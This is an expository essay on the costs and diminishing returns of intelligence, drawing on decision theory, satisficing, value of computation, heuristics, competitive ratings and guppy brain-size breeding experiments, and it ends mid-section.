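# How much intelligence to build, and where: costs, diminishing returns and the right level for an individual mind

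## Two questions about how much intelligence to build

Intelligence takes energy, time and money, in animals as well as machines. Biologists who wonder why some animals have large brains and others almost none, and engineers who decide how capable a system to install, both want to know how much intelligence is worth having. A thermostat needs almost none, because it only compares the temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. Giving it a mathematician's intelligence would make it far more expensive without keeping the room any closer to the set temperature. A honeybee needs more, because it has to learn which flowers hold nectar this week and stop visiting them when they run dry. A mathematician may spend years on a problem that nobody has solved.

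Two questions about how much intelligence to build are easy to confuse. The *allocation question* is which places, organisms, parts or tasks should get intelligence at all. The *level question* is how much intelligence a single mind should have. A hospital manager could decide to put no intelligence in the thermostats, a little in the infusion pumps and a lot in diagnosis, and still not know whether the diagnosing mind should match a good doctor or far exceed one. Someone can also believe that the best minds should grow without limit and still want most of the world's devices to have little or no intelligence.

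### What counts as intelligence

In both questions, intelligence means the ability to choose actions or answers that succeed across a range of problems, including new ones. The wording is close to that of the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who compared psychologists' definitions and condensed them into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also wrote the idea as a formula. For an agent $\pi$, take its expected score $V$ in every environment $\mu$ whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and add up the scores with weights:

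$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment $\mu$. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula is more a definition than a usable test, but it can still rank some agents. Deep Blue, which played only chess, ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation, because the learner can exploit some regularity in almost any environment.

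Success in this sense means expected success, leaving luck aside. Legg and Hutter imagine a player who wins ten dollars for every "yes" but, without any warning, will be shot for the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has missed the pattern and says "no" at that moment survives, even though "yes" was the more intelligent answer. They also point out that a complicated environment can be easy. If the agent gets the maximum reward whatever it does, a mind that does nothing will do as well as any other, so intelligence is wasted there.

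Intelligence differs from knowledge, since a library holds a great deal of knowledge but solves no problems. It also differs from speed and the number of copies. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and lists as further properties that its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The distinction matters because, as the economics newsletter Noahpinion points out, more machines could raise output a great deal even if no machine ever thinks much better than a clever person. Such a gain would be no evidence that a single mind should be cleverer. Intelligence is harder to separate from speed than from the number of copies. With unlimited time, blindly trying every possibility would solve many problems, so Legg and Hutter count quick learning as part of intelligence.

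Finally, a system is conscious if it has any experience. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat consciousness as independent of intelligence in principle, but argue that the features a general intelligence needs overlap closely with those central to theories of consciousness.

### Where to stop adding

The *marginal return* to intelligence is the extra benefit from one more unit of it, with everything else fixed. Amodei borrows the idea from economics and gives the example of an air force, which gains little from more pilots once it has run out of planes. Planes are a *complement* to pilots, an input that pilots need to be useful. The complements of intelligence include data, experiments, machines and time. In another of Amodei's examples, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and it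 is unclear whether a superintelligent physicist would do drastically better with the same data. Over a longer period the other inputs can change too, since a cleverer physicist might help to build a bigger accelerator sooner. The marginal return over a decade can therefore differ a lot from the return over a month.

*Irreducible error* is error that no reasoner can remove, whatever complements it has, because the outcome is partly random or the needed data do not exist. Even the best possible forecaster of a fair coin is right only half the time.

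A designer should add intelligence until the next unit would cost more than it is worth. Biologists can apply the same reasoning to evolution, which has no designer, by counting offspring instead of money. The right amount of intelligence depends on how the benefit grows. Let $x$ be the amount of intelligence, starting from 1, and consider three shapes for the benefit curve.

*Diminishing returns* means only that each further unit adds less than the one before. A benefit of $\log x$ (the natural logarithm) has diminishing returns, but it still grows without limit, and every doubling of $x$ adds the same 0.69.

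With a benefit of $1 - 1/x$, ten units bring 90% of all the benefit there will ever be, and a hundred units bring 99%. This curve has a *plateau*, a level beyond which further intelligence adds almost nothing. (The AI researcher François Chollet has conjectured that intelligence itself has an upper bound.)

If the benefit of intelligence $x$ is $x - x^2/20$, it rises until $x = 10$ and then falls. Past that point, more intelligence does harm even if it is free. A night watchman would have a benefit curve like this if his mind wandered more the cleverer he was.

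Now let the price of a unit fall a hundredfold:

| Benefit | Marginal return | Best level at a cost of 0.01 per unit | Best level at a cost of 0.0001 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log x$ | $1/x$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $1 - 1/x$ | $1/x^2$ | 10 | 100 |
| $x - x^2/20$ | $1 - x/10$ | 9.9 | 9.999 |

Lowering the cost of intelligence raises the best level a hundredfold on the logarithmic curve, tenfold on the plateau curve and by about one percent on the curve that turns down. Benefit minus cost eventually falls on all three curves, including the logarithmic one, where benefit has no upper limit. So if real data show cleverer animals or more capable machines ending up worse off on balance, the cost of intelligence may be the reason, even if intelligence itself does no harm.

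The marginal rule is enough to answer the level question. For the allocation question, a designer must also check whether the benefit left after subtracting the cost of the units covers the *standing cost*, which is the cost of having a capacity for learning even when it is idle (biologists call this constitutive cost). On the logarithmic curve, with each unit costing 0.01, the best level is 100, where the benefit is 4.6 and the units cost 1, leaving 3.6. If the standing cost is 4, the designer should build no intelligence there, even though each unit up to the hundredth would add at least as much benefit as it cost.

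A fixed budget also raises the question of how many minds to divide it among. On the logarithmic curve, a hundred units in one mind yield 4.6, while two minds of fifty units, working on separate tasks, yield a total of 7.8. The total rises to 36.8 at about 37 minds of 2.7 units each, then falls to zero at a hundred minds of one unit each. So there can be a strong case for many small minds even if the returns to enlarging a single mind never run out. This calculation assumes 37 separate tasks of equal value, none of which needs a large mind. Some tasks do need one, and proving 37 easy theorems is no substitute for proving a hard one. A designer who cannot sort the tasks beforehand can use a *cascade*, in which a small system tries each task first and passes the ones it fails to a larger system.

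### The problem of units

All of these curves have the level of intelligence, $x$, on the horizontal axis, but $x$ has no agreed unit. This is a serious gap because the shape of a curve depends on the unit. If we relabel the levels with $y = \log x$, a benefit of $\log x$ becomes $y$, a straight line with no diminishing returns, even though nothing in the world has changed. Relabelling cannot remove a peak or raise a ceiling on the benefit, but it can create or remove diminishing returns on the way up.

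An IQ score ranks a person against others of the same age, with the average set at 100. In *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, the psychologist Richard Haier (2014) warns against reading the scores like litres or grams. Someone with a score of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with 100, he writes, and a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier still classes the scores as an interval scale, though one that only estimates rank order. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* is stricter and calls them ordinal at best. Only an interval scale has additivity, which means that equal differences in score stand for equal differences in ability all along the scale. If IQ scores lack this property, a graph of income against IQ that flattened at the top could mean either that extra ability raises income less at that level or that each point there represents a smaller difference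 in ability.

Brain mass measures the amount of tissue, so a two-gram brain has twice as much as a one-gram brain. Because larger animals tend to have larger brains, biologists often use *relative brain size*, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Neither quantity measures how well the animal solves problems.

A test score has a maximum, so once a system answers everything correctly, the curve goes flat even if the system keeps improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, notes that single AI tests saturate quickly and combines many tests of different difficulty into one longer scale. This raises the maximum, but the size of a unit on the new scale still depends on the paper's statistical model. Even Legg and Hutter's formula has a highest possible score, which belongs to a theoretical agent called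 AIXI.

One way out is to replace the unit of intelligence on the axis with its cost in dollars, calories or hours of computing. A designer who knows the benefit and cost in the same unit needs nothing more to decide how much to build. But the answer then holds only for one way of building intelligence, and only while its costs stay the same.

Percentages can also make steady improvement look like acceleration in the lower half of the scale and slowing progress in the upper half. The LessWrong post *why do people think intelligence will be easy* compares two runs of accuracy scores. A predictor that goes from 6.25% to 12.5% to 25% to 50% doubles its successes each time, and its gains in percentage points grow. One that goes from 50% to 75% to 87.5% halves its errors each time, and its gains shrink.

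### One hundred steps

The same thing happens, with larger consequences, when a task has many steps. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability $p$. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the whole task, the chance of finishing $t$ steps is $p^t$. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate how many steps the system can finish with a given chance of success $s$. The answer is $\ln s / \ln p$, rounded up.

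| Reliability per step | Gain in percentage points | Chance of 100 steps without error | Task length at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | – | about 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 9 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.9 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.09 | 99% | 6,932 steps |

The second column shows smaller and smaller improvements, while each value in the last column is ten times the one before. The third column rises sharply twice and then flattens, because a system that finishes 90% of its hundred-step tasks has little left to gain on tasks of that length. On thousand-step tasks, the jump from 37% to 90% comes one row later.

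The long-task columns are no more correct than the others. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to give the opposite warning, that a small, steady rise in reliability per item can look like a sudden jump on an all-or-nothing score purely because of the scoring. The choice between the columns should depend on what somebody needs done. For a customer who wants single questions answered, the gains are 9 points and then 0.9. Sinha and colleagues argue for task length because employers often pay people for their time, so the value of a worker, human or not, may depend on the length of the jobs it can finish.

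The arithmetic also depends on its two assumptions. A system that notices and repairs its own errors will do better than $p^t$, and one that starts at reliability $p$ but becomes less reliable with each step will do worse. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, proposed that a constant risk of failure describes AI agents well. Ord has since withdrawn that proposal and now favours a risk that falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show whether the risk falls, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same apparent fall. It is safest to treat the table as an illustration of how much the choice of measure can change the shape of a curve.

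### What each kind of evidence can speak to

Using theories that account for the resources thinking uses, we can calculate when a rational agent should stop deliberating and prove that stopping early is sometimes right. But we have to learn from other sources how the benefit changes with more deliberation and how much the resources are worth.

Breeding experiments can show what animals lose by becoming more intelligent. Experimenters select animals for learning ability over many generations, then look at what else has changed. This is about as close as biology comes to adding a unit of intelligence and measuring the effect. The result holds only for one species in a laboratory, and for levels of ability close to where the animals began. Comparisons between species span much larger differences and mainly address allocation, meaning the ways of life in which brains grow or shrink. Because these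 comparisons are not experiments, a big brain and the success that goes with it may share some other cause.

Studies of people provide evidence on the level question, but they cover only the narrow range of human ability and measure it by rank. Measurements of AI systems extend beyond that range and allow better control, because engineers can change a system's size or computing budget while keeping the task the same. However, ceilings and all-or-nothing scores distort measurements of AI systems more than they distort studies of people.

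Economic models describe how output changes when intelligence becomes plentiful but the inputs that complement it do not. The result depends on how easily the modeller assumes one input can replace another. Models can show that this assumption matters, but they can't establish whether it is correct. Arguments for building one general mind or many limited ones concern how to divide intelligence within a system. They also consider factors such as safety, which a benefit curve for a single task leaves out.

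All of this evidence concerns benefits to a designer, an employer or a lineage of animals. Whether more intelligence would be good for the mind that has it is a question about value, which philosophers study largely through thought experiments. These can bring out what people care about in a life, but they cannot establish that returns to intelligence diminish.

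## When thinking is worth its cost in theory

Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, traditionally treats thinking as free. A rational person picks the option with the highest *expected utility*, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out in 1967. Under the theory, someone who bets on a remote digit of π must compute it, because they already know enough to do so, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether a theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that the attempt would end in paradox.

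Another statistician, I. J. Good, had already observed in his 1951 lecture *Rational Decisions* that rational rules take time and effort to apply, so real agents have reason to limit both. He still accepted maximizing expected utility as the standard.

### Stopping at good enough

The economist Herbert Simon wanted a rule that a creature with limited knowledge and computing power could follow. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed dividing outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones at a threshold called the *aspiration level*. The chooser examines options one at a time and takes the first that reaches that level, a method known as *satisficing*.

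Simon tried a version of this on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ continuations. He looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, and so had to examine fewer than a hundred continuations in each position.

Another of his examples is a house sale. If \$15,000 is acceptable, a seller who satisfices treats offers of \$16,000 and \$25,000 alike, which looks foolish if both are available at once. But offers usually come one after another, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. Simon showed that the best acceptance price on any day equals the average price the seller can expect by refusing and then following the best plan for the remaining days. Suppose one offer arrives on each of three days, equally likely to be anything from \$100,000 to \$200,000, and the house must be sold on the third. The third offer will average \$150,000,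 so on the second day the seller should refuse anything lower. Following that rule from the second day brings \$162,500 on average, so that is the best acceptance price for the first day.

This calculation needs almost complete knowledge of future offers. Simon expected real sellers to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust it. He thought that aspirations generally rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find, so nobody has to estimate the cost of further search.

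Satisficing can also go wrong, because someone who chooses by aspiration level can't weigh a small shortfall in one respect against a large gain in another. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, imagines a traveller who wants a hotel room under \$150 within five miles of a conference. The traveller passes over an excellent \$100 room six miles away and books a barely adequate one near the top of the price range.

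### The value of one more computation

The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald stayed closer to Good. In 1991 they proposed treating each step of reasoning as an action, with its own benefit and cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates their definition of the *value of computation*, which we can write as

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{later}}] - Q(b) - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]$$

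Here $b$ is what the reasoner currently believes and $c$ is a possible next step, such as working through one more chess move. $Q(b)$ is the expected utility of the option that looks best now. $Q_{\text{later}}$ is the expected utility of the option that will look best after the reasoner has taken step $c$ and any further steps worth taking. The results of those steps aren't known beforehand, so $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all possible results. The last term is the total cost of the steps, averaged the same way. The reasoner should keep thinking while some step has a positive value, and otherwise act.

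A step of thinking may not be worth taking even if it requires no time or effort. *Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's work, lists two reasons not to compute: the time required outweighs the gain, or the computation can't make a difference. For example, checking the forecast can't help someone decide whether to take an umbrella if they will take one regardless.

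The same approach handles Savage's problem about π. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) gives the example of a person who must decide whether a number is prime. Arithmetic determines the answer, but the person may not know it. If knowing the answer guarantees a payoff of 10 and the best available method yields about 1, then knowing is worth close to 9, and a computation that costs more than that is not worth doing.

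### An example with two options

Suppose a chooser has to pick between two options that look equally good at first. Each observation points to the better one with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the chooser goes with the majority. With three observations, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.6^3 + 3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.648$$

In this example, each observation costs 2 and a wrong choice is worth nothing. The last three columns show the expected payoff minus the cost of observing, for three values of a right choice.

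| Observations | Chance of a right choice | Right choice worth 10 | Worth 100 | Worth 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | **5.0** | 50.0 | 500 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 58.0 | 598 |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.5 | **58.8** | 642 |
| 5 | 0.683 | −3.2 | 58.3 | 673 |
| 51 | about 0.93 | −93 | −9 | **824** |

The best number of observations is none at the lowest stake, three at the middle one and 51 at the highest. Accuracy follows the same curve in all three cases, with diminishing returns and a plateau at 1, so the stakes alone determine how much cognition is needed here. But if each observation were right only half the time, no stake would justify making one.

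*Selecting Computations* (2012) proves a general limit on how long to think. On average, the best policy takes no more steps than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a step. Perfect information would raise the chance of a right choice in this example from 0.5 to 1, so the limits are 2.5, 25 and 250 observations, all well above the best numbers.

At a stake of 100, observing raises the chooser's result from 50 to 58.8, so the ability to observe is worth building only if its standing cost is below 8.8 per choice.

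A chooser who can stop at any time does better than one who fixes the number of observations beforehand. At a stake of 100, the best plan is to stop once one option leads by two observations. The chooser then makes 3.8 observations on average, is right 69% of the time and is left with 61.5 after costs. At a stake of 1,000, the best plan is to wait for a lead of nine, which takes an average of about 43 observations and leaves 889 after costs.

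This plan fails if the chooser looks only one step ahead. After the first observation, a second can only confirm the leader or produce a tie, so by itself it can't improve the choice. A chooser who considers one further observation at a time will therefore stop after the first, even with 1,000 at stake. *Selecting Computations* calls such a policy myopic and proves that whenever it continues, the best policy does too, so its only mistake is stopping too soon. The second observation does carry information, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) studies when gaining information is the same as improving a decision. The two are the same when stated probabilities are scored by a rule called log loss, but not for decisions in general.

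So far, each observation has reduced the payoff by a fixed amount. In *The Problem of Thinking Too Much*, the mathematician Persi Diaconis (2003) describes the prevailing advice as maximising expected utility per unit of time, which can change how many observations are best. Suppose an observation takes a minute, carrying out the choice takes thirty, and an endless queue of equally valuable choices is waiting. Three observations then give the highest expected value per minute, whether a right choice is worth 10 or 1,000, because a higher stake also makes the waiting choices more valuable. If carrying out a choice takes only ten minutes, one observation is best. For a busy mind, the best amount of thinking depends on how a decision's stakes compare with those of everything else it could be thinking about.

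### Judging a whole mind

Instead of judging one step at a time, a designer can judge the complete procedure by which a mind decides. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, writes the value of a procedure $\pi$ (here just a label, with no connection to the number) as

$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

where $U$ is how well it performs in its environment and $C$ is what it costs to run. Icard illustrates this with a mail-sorting machine that Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian analysed in 1995. The machine has several neural networks for reading postcodes, and the more accurate ones may take longer. If the next parcel arrives before the machine has finished with the last, the machine jams. With a fixed deadline, it should run the best network that fits in the time. If parcels arrive at unpredictable moments, it can be better to run several fast networks in order of increasing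 quality, so that some answer is always ready.

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths use the same idea to study people, under the name *resource-rational analysis*. They ask what problem a mental ability solves, which operations the mind can use and how much time or effort each one takes. They then work out the best procedure within those limits and compare it with what people do. They have applied this method to anchoring, the habit of starting an estimate from a number that comes to mind and adjusting it too little. If every adjustment takes time, it can be best to stop before reaching the most accurate estimate.

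Simon objected in 1991 that studying bounded rationality is different from studying optimisation, and that the mind's solutions to hard problems tend to be somewhat arbitrary. The analysis can also become circular, because a researcher who chooses the costs after seeing the behaviour can make almost any habit look optimal. It is more convincing when somebody has measured the costs independently, or when it correctly predicts how behaviour will change as time becomes more valuable.

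### Learning or instinct

An animal may inherit a fixed response or learn one from experience. The biologist David Stephens argued in 1991 that we have to distinguish change between generations from change within a life. If the best response is always the same, natural selection can build it in, and learning is only a disadvantage. If conditions change from one moment to the next, past experience is useless. Learning is worthwhile when the world changes too much for a fixed response but stays stable long enough within a life for the animal to use what it has learned.

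Aimee Dunlap and Stephens developed this in a 2009 model that separates how predictable the best action is from how reliable experience is. In a simplified version, avoiding red berries is the best response in a fraction $f$ of generations, where $f$ is at least one half, and an early taste points to the right response with probability $r$. An animal that avoids red berries by instinct is right with probability $f$, and one that goes by its own experience is right with probability $r$, so learning helps only if $r$ is greater than $f$.

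With $f = 0.9$ and $r = 0.8$, an animal should keep avoiding red berries even after one has tasted good. The chance that red berries are bad and the taste was misleading is $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, while the chance that they are good and the taste was accurate is $0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The taste is informative, but it doesn't change the best choice. If $f$ is 0.6 instead, learning raises the animal's success by 20 percentage points. But if there is also a 30% chance that conditions reverse between the taste and the next meal, $r$ falls from 0.8 to 0.62 and the advantage shrinks to 2 points.

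Any advantage from learning must also outweigh its drawbacks, which biologists have measured in breeding experiments. A long-lived animal that can use a lesson hundreds of times gains more from it than one that will use it once.

Dunlap and Stephens tested their model by breeding fruit flies for thirty generations under different patterns of change. Some patterns favoured learning and others selected against it. Niemelä, Vainikka and colleagues (2012, *How does variation in the environment and individual cognition explain...*) extend the argument to cognition in general. Their untested hypothesis is that cognition is most beneficial in moderately variable environments. They compare the Norwegian rat, which lives in variable conditions and keeps learning from other rats to eat new foods, with the black rat, whose surroundings are stable and whose habits are largely fixed after youth. The comparison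 is weak support, because the two species may differ in many other ways. Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025, *Nematode mind*) likewise write that learning is favoured when conditions vary within a single generation but remain relatively predictable.

### Simple rules and scarce data

In the models above, more evidence or thought never makes a decision worse, though it takes time and other resources. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that it can. When data are scarce, a simple rule that ignores much of the information may predict better than a complex one that uses it all. He calls such cases *less-is-more effects*.

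His explanation rests on two sources of error. *Bias* is the error that comes from a method's wrong assumptions, however much data it has. *Variance* is the error that comes from fitting chance variation in a particular sample. Suppose we want to estimate a town's average July temperature from a few years of readings, and single years typically differ from the true average by 6 degrees. The mean of $n$ readings has an average squared error of $36/n$, all of it variance. A cruder method is to always use the national average, which for this town is 3 degrees off. Its squared error is always 9, all of it bias. The cruder method is better with one to three readings, equally good with four, and worse with more.

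Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared such methods on twenty real data sets in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999). The task in each was to say which of two options scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. *Multiple regression* calculates the best weight for every clue. *Tallying* counts the clues that favor each option. *Take-the-best* goes through the clues from most to least reliable and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two options.

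| Method | Correct on the data used to set it up | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |
| Tallying | 73% | 69% |
| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |

Regression fitted the old data best but predicted the new data worst. Take-the-best used only 2.4 clues per decision on average, while the other two methods used 7.7.

But the differences on new data are small, and the penalty for complexity shrinks as samples grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no simple rule of this type does well on every standard data set, though for almost every set some simple rule does. Somebody still has to find the right rule. The psychologist Robin Dawes, an early champion of simple rules, predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. The rule was right for 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy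 ones, but a person had to think of counting those two things, and Dawes considered that choice the hard part.

A more capable reasoner can also use the simple rule when it works best, or mix it with the complex one. With a single temperature reading, weighting the reading 20% and the national average 80% gives an expected squared error of 7.2, lower than either method alone. *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018), by Paula Parpart and colleagues, also found that the best predictions on real data usually came from methods between full regression and the simple rules. These results suggest that less-is-more effects come from trusting a small sample too much. They are evidence against using complicated methods everywhere, but only weak evidence that a mind could be too intelligent.

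But more data doesn't always correct the errors of an elaborate method. Diaconis describes starting with a simple, satisfactory way to predict coin tosses, then adding the physics of each coin's speed and spin. To use the improved model, the statistician must state beliefs about an infinite-dimensional space of possibilities. In similar problems, experienced statisticians have proposed starting assumptions that lead to growing certainty in a wrong answer as data accumulate. Some AI models also do worse when they reason for too long.

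For some problems, a quick rule is guaranteed to come close to the best answer. Diaconis mentions packing two suitcases as evenly as possible, a task for which nobody knows an efficient exact method. Ron Graham's rule is to take the objects from heaviest to lightest and put each in whichever suitcase is lighter so far. With weights of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, this produces suitcases of 7 and 5 when 6 and 6 was possible. Graham proved that the heavier suitcase never exceeds its lowest possible weight by more than a sixth, so that is the most that further thinking could gain.

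### When the problem is an opponent

The most serious objection to the idea that some level of intelligence is enough is that rivals can improve too. Crossing a river doesn't get harder when engineers learn to build better bridges, but when a chess player improves, the game gets harder for everyone else. Where the payoff depends on being smarter than an opponent, there may be no level that is enough.

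Chess ratings show how this works. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a system in which a player who leads by $D$ rating points has an expected score per game of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players expect 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Against an opponent who never improves, the returns to a growing lead diminish and reach a plateau just below 1.

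But the formula depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. If two equal players both gain 400 points, each still has an expected score of 0.5. If only one of them gains a point, that player's expected score rises by about 0.0014, whether they are beginners or champions. If a win is worth 1,000, that point is worth about 1.44. As long as a point costs less than that, both players have a reason to buy more, although if both do, neither gains an advantage and both bear the cost.

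Rivalry can keep the benefit of intelligence from levelling off, but sensible spending still has a limit. Nobody can gain more than 1,000 from a prize of 1,000, so the race must end when further points become too expensive or one player gives up.

The formula also describes results at a game rather than measuring intelligence directly. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so a genius has no advantage over a careful child. Chess also has a ceiling in principle, because every position is objectively won, lost or drawn, but analysing the game exhaustively would involve more positions than there are molecules in the universe. More intelligence keeps improving results only if the game is deep enough and skill decides the outcome.

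The *social-intelligence hypothesis* applies similar reasoning to evolution. In *The Social Function of Intellect* (1976), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates evolved higher intelligence mainly for dealing with one another, since their practical problems seemed too easy to require it. When cleverer animals leave more offspring, the next generation faces cleverer companions and needs still more intelligence to compete. On this view, intelligence would keep growing until the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. But members of a group also cooperate and learn from each other, and when they do, one animal's gain need not be another's loss.

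Deciding where to build more intelligence therefore means looking for where there are opponents. A trader or a bank's security team, unlike a thermostat, has opponents, so the right amount of intelligence for them depends on how much their opponents have.

### Deciding how much to think

To stop thinking at the right moment, a reasoner has to judge what more thinking would bring, and that judgement also takes thought. Thorstad gives the example of deciding how much to save for retirement. Before choosing an amount, you could choose a method of deliberating about it, and before that you could consider how to choose the method, and so on without end. This is the *regress problem*. It matters in practice too, because choosing one's computations optimally is harder than reasoning optimally, according to a proof reported in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018).

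One answer is to follow the series of decisions to its end. The economists Barton Lipman and Philippe Mongin did this in different ways. Lipman showed that, under certain conditions, the ever larger decision problems converge on a final one that contains the options from every level. Mongin looked for a level beyond which further deliberation always leads to the same action. Both answers are mathematically neat, but Thorstad doubts that endless chains of problems are of much relevance to a limited mind. Mongin's solution also exists only if the method of deliberation leads to the same action whatever the facts are, which is usually irrational.

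The philosopher Jon Elster's answer is to satisfice, which means to stop deliberating at some point and act. Thorstad agrees that one must stop somewhere, but objects that satisficing doesn't explain why stopping is rational. Deciding how good an option must be, and in what order to search the options, can itself take deliberation.

Thorstad's own answer is to judge each level separately. An action is rational if no other action would have been better in expectation, and a way of deliberating is rational if no other way would have been, counting its costs. The two verdicts can differ. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball together cost \$1.10, and the bat costs \$1.00 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, though the right answer is 5. Suppose quick answers like this are right 95% of the time, a mistake loses 10 points and checking uses 1 point. Checking then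 saves only 0.5 points on average, so never checking is a sensible policy even though it sometimes produces a wrong answer. The economist Frank Knight had written in 1921 that in such cases "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad's separation of levels removes the contradiction, because it can be rational not to check an answer that is itself irrational.

Icard answers the regress differently, by treating the formula $V = U - C$ as a standard for judging a mind from outside, which the mind itself need not calculate. This is convincing for a designer, since a mail-sorting machine can follow a good procedure without ever considering another. But it doesn't explain how an animal or a person comes to have a good procedure. Evolution and learning may supply one, but Icard notes that the best procedure can be as hard to find as the solution to the original task, even for evolution.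 We should therefore expect natural minds to have workable habits for when to stop thinking, but we shouldn't assume those habits are the best possible.

Rough judgements can be enough. Tolpin and Shimony's *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* (2010) considers which measurements to make before acting. It replaced careful estimates of each measurement's value with crude ones, which saved much of the computation with little loss in the quality of decisions. People may do something similar using feelings. On a view that Thorstad describes as increasingly popular, we control our thinking largely by attending to the feelings it produces, without forming beliefs about how it works.

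Diaconis once spent so long deciding whether to move from Stanford to Harvard that he bored his friends. One of them suggested that, as a leading decision theorist, he should list the pros and cons and estimate his expected utility. "Come on, Sandy, this is serious," he replied. He later thought he should have made the list, if only to find out what he really wanted.

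## What breeding experiments show about the price of learning

The theory of costly thinking assumes that somebody already knows what a mind costs. Biologists can measure part of that cost with breeding experiments.

Species that differ in brain size usually differ in diet, lifespan and habitat too. In a breeding experiment, all the animals come from one stock and live in the same conditions, and the experimenter picks the parents of each generation by a single trait. Biologists call the accompanying changes in other traits *correlated responses*. Small populations also drift apart by chance, so experimenters breed several separate lines. Chance alone would make every selected line do worse than its partner line on a given measure one time in eight with three pairs of lines, and one time in 256 with eight pairs.

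### Guppies bred for brain size

Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and their colleagues began their breeding experiments in 2011 with guppies whose ancestors came from a river in Trinidad. They set up three replicate populations of 75 breeding pairs each. Weighing a guppy's brain means killing the fish, so the biologists let each pair breed at least twice first (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, 2015). They then weighed both parents' brains, compared each with the weight expected for a fish of that length, and added the two results. In each replicate, offspring of the 15 highest-scoring pairs founded a large-brained line, and offspring of the 15 lowest-scoring pairs founded a small-brained line.

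After two generations, relative brain size differed by 9% between the large-brained and small-brained lines, and in males of the third generation by 13.8%. By the fifth generation the difference was 15.4%, and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*). Body size stayed the same.

Part of this gap came from shrinking brains. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, compared the third generation with unselected guppies. Large-brained males had brains 3.9% heavier than those of unselected males, while small-brained males had brains 8.1% lighter. For females the figures were 4.0% heavier and 2.8% lighter. So large-brained males may do better than small-brained ones because selection harmed the small-brained fish,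 and we can't assume that enlarging an ordinary guppy's brain would help it as much.

The first learning test used cards with two or four symbols, placed on either side of the tank. During training, each female always found food beside the same number. The experimenters then put up the cards without food and noted which side she swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, 2013). Food is a poor incentive for male guppies, so Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues gave males a maze with females at the end (*A larger brain confers a benefit*, 2014). Large-brained males learned the route faster.

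The large-brained lines also produced fewer offspring, and their guts were 8% smaller in females and 20% smaller in males. The gut result fits the *expensive tissue hypothesis*, which holds that an animal can fuel a larger brain only by shrinking another organ that uses a lot of energy.

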